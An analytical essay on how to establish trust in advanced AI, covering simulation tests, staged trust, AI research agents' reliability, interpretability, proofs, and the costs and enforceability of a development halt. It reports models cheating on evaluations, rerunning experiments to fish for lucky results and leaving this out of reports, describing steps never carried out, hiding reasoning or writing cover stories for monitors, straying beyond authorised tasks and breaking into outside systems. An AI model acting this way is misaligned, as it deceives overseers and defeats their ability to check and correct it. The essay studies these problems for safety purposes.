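Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that an AI is behaving well only until it gets an opportunity. They give it 300 simulated opportunities, and it takes none of them. If a treacherous AI would mistake 1% of simulations for reality, it would have had a 95% chance of taking at least one opportunity, so the researchers should lower their estimate from 20% to about 1%. If a treacherous AI would never mistake a simulation for reality, their estimate should stay at 20%, however many simulations they run.

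The models that broke into outside companies in 2026 mostly mistook real systems for simulated ones. This suggests that current models can't reliably tell the difference, which is good for testing. But the incidents also show that models already consider whether they are being tested, and they will probably get better at recognizing tests.

A model can spoil a test more simply, by cheating. METR tried to measure the longest software tasks, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these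 figures robust, though it still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. The problem extends beyond this model, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening.

### Trust in stages

No test of a weak system can settle how a powerful one will behave, so many researchers hope to extend trust gradually. People would start with AIs that could do little harm and use them to build and check AIs that they would trust with more power. Such a plan might have four stages.

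| Stage | What the AI may do | What people would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest experiments and look for flaws in other models | Their own checks of every suggestion |
| 2 | Run experiments in an isolated data centre | Checks of a sample, with older models as monitors |
| 3 | Help to train and test its successor | Tests that people understand, and the judgement of AIs from stage 2 |
| 4 | Work for long periods in the outside world | The successor's record, and the judgement of AIs from stage 3 |

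A bank might treat a new employee this way, trusting them with small sums before large ones. Each step is much smaller than a leap from the laboratory to running a country's power grid, and people can stop if the evidence at one stage is bad. The weakness is that a patient thief would also handle small sums honestly. By stage 4, people would depend largely on what earlier AIs had told them.

An error could therefore pass from stage to stage. Suppose each new generation has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the previous generation's checks catch 80% of flaws. Each stage then has a 2% chance of letting a flaw through, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten stages is about 18%.

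If the later checks are independent, that flaw has only a 0.16% chance of escaping four more. But an AI with the flaw may pass it on to its successor and may also be bad at noticing it there. In the worst case, the later checks don't make the flaw any more likely to be caught. Staged trust therefore depends more on how different the checks are than on how many there are. Using models from rival companies as checkers would help, though they learn from much of the same data and may share some faults.

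Developers could lose control even if no AI plots against them. Maier and colleagues describe automated AI research as a direct route to losing control. If developers fail to give an AI that does research the goal they intended, its work will tend to produce systems with characteristics nobody wanted. An AI that slightly preferred methods with impressive scores over methods that worked could produce such systems while trying to be helpful.

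The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that if people can't be sure of controlling a more powerful AI that they switch on, an AI that switches on a more powerful one has the same problem. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) treats this as a distinct version of the control problem. This is partly bad news for the staged plan, since even an honest AI might misjudge its successor. But an AI with its own goals would also have a reason not to build a successor that it couldn't control.

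### How good and how honest AI researchers are

The staged plan needs AIs that are good at research and honest about what they find. Evidence from autumn 2026 is more encouraging about their ability than their honesty.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. It used eight new AI research tasks, including one kind that involved aligning a model against hostile prompts. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each task. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

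By this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

Each of these tasks had a fast, reliable score, but alignment research has no such score for whether an AI is trustworthy. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and because the experts had seen the score, the comparison may exaggerate the models' weakness.

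Models were also worse than experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the lack of new ideas reflects the tasks more than the models.

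Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gave two models a harder problem. They had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models hadn't seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much slower its method was. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

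Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this would be the effect. Fable 5 wrote that some runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

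Repeating a test and reporting only the best result would be particularly damaging in safety research. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 safety methods, of which ten work, and a useless method has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. About 50 useless methods will pass along with the ten good ones, so about 17% of the apparent successes are real. If the AI instead tests each method up to 20 times and reports the best result, 64% of the useless methods will pass, and fewer than 2% of the apparent successes will be real.

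Epoch AI also gave models some of its staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

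Larger studies found similar problems. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. The systems produced 135 papers, and about 114 failed a scientific integrity check, usually because the AI described steps it had never carried out. GPT-6 Astra both wrote papers and judged them, and 11 of the 21 papers that passed were its own. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

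Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a more favourable result. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents each led a study, and in blind comparisons their papers scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and for matching claims to evidence. The agents often corrected their own mistakes in public. But only 20% of their papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. When reviewers saw only the text, agents frequently overstated findings of no effect and missed errors in code. Running the code revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they only read the work.

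AI may therefore be most useful for the parts of alignment research where people or ordinary software can easily check the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, points out that most tests of AI agents' research ability cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. In other parts of alignment research, people have to check each result carefully, and the time this takes limits how much automation can speed up the work.

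### Models that developers held back

Developers' own decisions also provide evidence. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

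This shows that tests can reveal serious faults in a model and that a company will sometimes act on them at considerable cost, but it is weaker evidence about models that pass. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz considers it "pretty misaligned" and very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which would be especially bad in a system that other AIs were supposed to check.

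Anthropic said that its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, did as well as or better than its other recent models on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Outside organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the two models before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are much more capable than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to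 satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

The accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But they come from people who have seen the systems, and neither company contradicted them in its reply. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

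Anthropic's last point matters for the staged plan. One option under discussion is for companies to keep their strongest models in-house, where they would continue to do research. The models would then help build and test their successors, as in stage 3, before anyone had good evidence that they should be trusted with stage 2. Fewer outsiders would also be able to notice problems.

### Looking inside the model

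Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. Their work might provide the evidence that behavioural tests can't, because an AI that behaved well while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would presumably have to represent that plan somewhere in those numbers.

Researchers could train some models to deceive people, then build a detector that recognises deception from the models' internal activity. But the detector would need testing, and the rule of three applies to those tests too. The detector might also work only on the kind of deception that researchers had created, and miss a kind that arose by accident during ordinary training.

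Using the detector repeatedly could gradually make it less reliable. If it missed one deceptive model in 100, and developers kept retraining and retesting until a model passed, they would have about a 40% chance of passing a deceptive one within 50 attempts. Developers could reserve one detector for a final check, but it would also slowly become less reliable if they returned to training whenever a model failed.

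Interpretability can be useful without being perfect. The staged plan most needs a check that doesn't rely on a model's behaviour, and a detector that caught half of all deceptive models from their internals would provide one.

### What a mathematical proof could cover

A proof can cover every possible situation, including those that were never tested. Yampolskiy accepts that this already works for simple programs. For example, people can verify the source code of a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he considers such a program fully controllable and safe.

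Proving properties of a large model is much harder. It has billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand, and if it reads 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible inputs. AI systems can help, since they can now prove very difficult theorems. Computers can check the proofs, so this is one of the few kinds of safety work that people could safely leave to an AI they didn't trust.

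But somebody still has to state what the proof should show. "The AI never sends money without a valid key" is a statement about software, and people could probably prove it for a carefully designed payment system. To prove "The AI never harms anyone", they would first have to define harm mathematically, and a proof that used a bad definition would give false confidence. Even the payment proof would assume that the hardware worked and that nobody manipulated the person who held the key. Proof therefore seems more promising for the limits around an AGI than for its motives.

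### Arguments that the problem can't be solved

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He concludes that it has no complete solution, even in principle, and that people can hope at best for "Safer AI", not AI that is 100% safe.

This conclusion depends on which case he considers and how much safety he requires. He considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He expects that people will eventually have to face the worst case as the technology progresses, and will get only one chance at it. He also holds that partial safety has no value when human survival is at stake.

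The last assumption is the hardest to accept. People would have excellent reason to prefer a plan with a 1% chance of catastrophe to one with a 15% chance, though neither would be completely safe. Yampolskiy's view is stronger if the risk never ends than if most of the danger comes in a single transition that people could make much safer.

Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Yudkowsky, who warned against declaring the problem impossible too soon. The claim that no safe AI can exist covers every mind anyone could design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Some humans are kind and wish they were kinder, so minds of roughly the right sort already exist. However, a safe AI would help people only if they could recognise that it was safe.

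Maier and colleagues make a more specific argument, which begins with the point that a trained model never exactly satisfies the objective its developers gave it, contrary to common belief. A finite model can't represent the ideal solution perfectly, the training sample is incomplete, and developers stop training before the model reaches the best possible result. The objective also only approximates what people want.

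These gaps may be harmless, as small errors in building a bridge usually are. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation can make them dangerous, through an effect called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Call a model's real quality *G* and its score *M*, so that the error in the score is

*ξ* = *M* − *G*

What happens as developers push for higher scores depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme differences in real quality.

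Suppose a developer trains many candidate models and keeps the one with the highest test score. Nearly all of them have a real quality between 40 and 60, which the test measures accurately. One in 1,000 has learned to fool the test, so it scores 120 although its real quality is only 20. With ten candidates, the developer has about a 1% chance of choosing a model that fools the test. With 10,000, the developer is almost certain to choose one, which doubles the score but makes the chosen model much worse. If the test's errors never exceeded a point or two, adding candidates would have kept helping.

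The mathematical results behind this argument apply to particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues infer that general-purpose AI is probably in the harmful category, because human preferences are so complicated that scores can differ from real quality in many ways. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it. To conclude that a bad model would lead to loss of control, the argument also assumes that the model is an agent and that agents tend to seek power. Carlsmith and Bales both think that whether an agent seeks power depends on its goals and circumstances.

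Maier and colleagues also say that nobody can find the breaking point in advance because nobody can write *G* as a formula. But people can often judge quality without a formula. The developer in the example could examine the model that scored 120, notice that its work was poor, and go back to an earlier one. This defence works only while people can recognise poor work, and an AGI's work would be hard to judge in the cases where a mistake mattered most.

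They conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting model size. If they are right that the breaking point is unknown, nobody can say how much margin the limit leaves. It might be too high to prevent a disaster, or so low that people lose years of benefits from systems that would have been safe.

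## What delay costs and how long a halt could last

A limit that stops developers before their systems become dangerous also delays any good those systems would have done. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Hundreds of millions more live in extreme poverty. An AGI that cured diseases and made goods much cheaper could help most of these people. Waiting also leaves everyone exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-aligned superintelligence might help prevent.

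But cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. If AGI could prevent every death, a year's delay would have to cut that chance by more than 0.76 points to save more lives than it lost. If AGI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 0.38 points. Counting people who haven't been born yet lowers the threshold almost to zero, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and a short delay would prevent very few.

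### A simple model of waiting

The numbers in this model are invented. If people build AGI now, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so that after *t* years the risk is 20% × 0.9^*t*. Each year of waiting also adds a 0.2% chance of some other catastrophe. The first year of preparation removes 2 points of AI risk and the tenth removes about 0.8. Waiting pays until the yearly gain has fallen to 0.2 points:

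2 × 0.9^*t* = 0.2, which gives *t* ≈ 22 years

If other catastrophes add 1% a year instead, waiting stops paying after about 7 years.

| Years of preparation | Remaining AI risk | Total risk if other dangers add 0.2% a year | Total risk if they add 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 9.6% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| 22 | 2.0% | 6.2% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 39.6% |

When other dangers are small, waiting too long does fairly little harm, since even a 50-year wait carries less than half the risk of starting now. When they are large, waiting 22 years is slightly worse than not waiting at all. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two kinds of risk and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder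 therefore warns that spreading safety techniques won't always reduce the danger, presumably because the techniques could tempt these people to go ahead sooner.

The model's most important omission is the possibility that preparation achieves nothing. In that case, a 22-year wait would raise the total risk from 20% to about 23%. Preparation might also work for five years and then stall, which would leave the AI risk at 12% however long people waited. They might not notice the stall, because nobody can measure this risk directly and safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones.

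The model also assumes that a halt causes no harm and is perfectly enforced, so it leaves out secret projects, wars over inspections and governments that abuse their new powers. It assumes that other dangers stay constant, although existing AI could make them worse, for example by helping people design weapons. It also leaves out the people who die of ordinary causes during the halt.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

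Bostrom's argument centers on ordinary deaths. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and asks which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. He deliberately leaves out future generations.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have about 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is between now and never, launching now increases life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that everyone dies satisfies

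(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

When people can also choose to wait, the best delay in his basic model is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the AI risk today and *r* is the rate at which preparation reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ (1/40) before superintelligence and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

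| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and preparation is slow but useful. Very fast preparation is soon finished, and there is no reason to wait for preparation that achieves nothing.

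If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay is 8 months, compared with 22 years in the simple model. His delay is shorter because he uses a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from any cause, while the simple model uses a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. His other assumptions matter less in this case. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the delay to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. It rises to 1.1 years if, in addition, people care less about extra years the more they already have.

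In a more realistic version of Bostrom's model, researchers learn fastest just after AGI exists, because they can now study the real system. He would therefore move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The length of the pause would depend on test results, but the tests in his model are weak. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 51% chance of passing three tests in a row, and one with a 10% risk has a 73% chance.

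A late pause makes sense only if people can safely contain an AGI while they study it. The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have struggled to contain their strongest models cast doubt on whether they can. Competition is another obstacle. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, but notes that any lead is now a few months at most.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

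The model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A constant 2.5% annual chance of dying would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times Bostrom's own figure. Real deaths are fewer because most people are young and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate of 0.76% a year, his formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right delay is probably a little shorter than 11 years, since people would grow older while they waited, but it is still much longer than 8 months.

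Leaving out future generations matters at least as much. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for people born later. In the same 20% case, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000 years. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

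The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model includes people's well-being but mostly leaves out what they want. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

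Bostrom told several critics in the discussion of his paper that the interests of existing people are only one part of a reasonable view, but worth analysing separately. He also said that the paper doesn't support any particular policy. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the surgery comparison sounds like advice, and he rarely repeats the condition it depends on. The comparison is also imperfect because patients who choose an operation risk only their own lives.

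Other readers pointed out that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. If a treatment were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, he says, waiting 50 years would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does today. Narrow AI systems, which most proposed bans would allow, might help find such a treatment.

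The model also has only two outcomes, long life for everyone or death for everyone. Several commenters worried that a few powerful people might control an obedient superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or keep the new medicine for themselves. People who expect either result have less to gain from an early launch and more reason to settle who will control the system before it is launched.

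### How long a halt could hold

Suppose these arguments persuade governments to wait 20 years. A halt enforced by counting chips gets harder to maintain as algorithms improve. If training a dangerous model takes *C* FLOP today, a hidden project can manage *c*, and better algorithms divide the requirement by *k* each year, the project catches up after

*T* = ln(*C*/*c*) / ln *k* years

The next table assumes that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today and that a good personal computer is a tenth as fast as one H100 chip. Both figures are invented. Each project runs for two years once it has enough computing power.

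| Computing needed each year | Until 16 hidden H100s are enough | Until one personal computer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 6 years | 11 years |
| Divided by 1.5 | 17 years | 30 years |
| Divided by 1.1 | 72 years | 126 years |

The top row uses the rate that MIRI's researchers cite for recent years. If personal computers also doubled in speed every two years, the 11 years would fall to about eight. A 20-year halt would therefore require governments to slow research as well as count chips, and a permanent one would require research to stop almost completely.

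A common objection to a permanent ban is that it would eventually have to cover personal computers. Bostrom mentions that a pause could last until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern it. Inspectors can visit a few thousand data centres, but they can't watch billions of laptops without the kind of surveillance that supporters of a ban say they want to avoid.

One commenter replied to Bostrom that a successful pause would stop progress in chips and algorithms too, and that large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material. This seems right about data centres, but algorithms are harder to control because a few people can discover one with modest equipment, and existing AI models can help them. Progress in algorithms might slow by itself, since researchers may run out of easy improvements or find that some abilities need a lot of computing,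 but a government couldn't count on that when it signed a treaty.

A halt could also last too long. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps waiting another minute before getting into cold water. Officials who are neither old nor ill might always prefer to wait a little longer, and so might their successors. Competition usually prevents such procrastination, so the danger is greatest under a single international body that can extend the halt whenever it likes.

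### Cheaper to run or cheaper to train

Roodman and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The estimate doesn't cover the cost of training a model, which figures for the falling cost of AI often mix up with the cost of running one.

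The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. One reader added that AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall may reflect investors' money rather than better technology. Estimates also depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

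None of this measures training. Developers can even make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. Using 13 in place of 3 in the table above would wrongly shorten the estimated time before a personal computer could train a dangerous model from 11 years to under five.

Once someone has stolen or published a dangerous model, running costs determine how many copies a criminal can afford to run. Much of the 13-fold fall comes from new models that reach old scores more cheaply. A ban on training would therefore slow the fall too, though people could still find cheaper ways to run the models they already had.

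### How close the open models are

A halt can't remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it matters how good they are when it begins. Sebastian Raschka measures how far they lag behind closed models by counting the days between an open model's release and that of the earliest closed model on public sale that scored at least as well on a fixed index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open model. Most other leading open models have been between two and six months behind at release.

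The lag looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on these private tests, compared with 4–6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they know. Either gap would be longer if it included companies' unreleased models.

Most people who download the best open models can't run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and a Mozilla report lists 64 or more specialised chips to run it. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points lower than the best overall on a widely used index. Controlling data centres would therefore still limit what people could do with today's open models. That limit may not last long, since Epoch AI found that models for consumer hardware catch up within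 a year.

If governments waited for a closed model to prove dangerous before halting development, they might have about three months before an open model could match it. A halt would preserve that gap if it covered every developer, but not if it covered only American companies, since most of the leading open models are Chinese.

### What forecasters expect

The best-known recent forecasts use different definitions.

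| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | A 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can | A chance of over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
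| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

The forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The timelines are far shorter than before. Until November, even the author who expected automated AI research soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for such a large revision.

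Legg and Hassabis both helped found the AI company DeepMind. Legg's forecast, reported by Digg, uses a less demanding standard for AGI than Hassabis's. According to *The Free Press Journal*, Hassabis proposes testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which very few humans could have done. The two men therefore disagree less than their forecast dates suggest. Both work for a company that hopes to build AGI, so they know the technology well but may be inclined to expect success.

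If AGI does arrive by 2028, every path has less time to prepare.

| Path | What an early arrival would change |
|---|---|
| AI that helps while humans decide | Useful helpers come sooner, but developers have little time to learn whether they stay obedient |
| Authority for an AI with good values | Research on extrapolated volition and social instincts would almost certainly be unfinished |
| A halt | Governments have to agree within months, and each year of the halt postpones benefits that were already close |
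| Many AIs with strong defences | Software defences might be ready, but air filters in millions of buildings would not |
| A negotiated slowdown | Plan A's agreement in 2029 would come after AI had begun to replace AI researchers |

In the simple model, one year of preparation lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%, whereas 13 years would lower it to about 5%. A short timeline to AGI therefore strengthens the case for delay, but also makes delay harder to achieve. It makes a late pause like the one Bostrom recommends more important too, since most of the preparation would have to happen after AGI existed.

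The forecasts could easily be wrong. If governments imposed a halt in 2027 and AGI turned out to have been decades away, people would have lost few of AGI's benefits to the halt, but Bostrom warns that they might decide it had been pointless and refuse to support another one when they needed it. Governments could avoid having to choose a date by agreeing to stop when AI reaches a stated level of ability. They would still have to find the chips and train the inspectors beforehand, and on the shortest of these forecasts they have about a year to do it.
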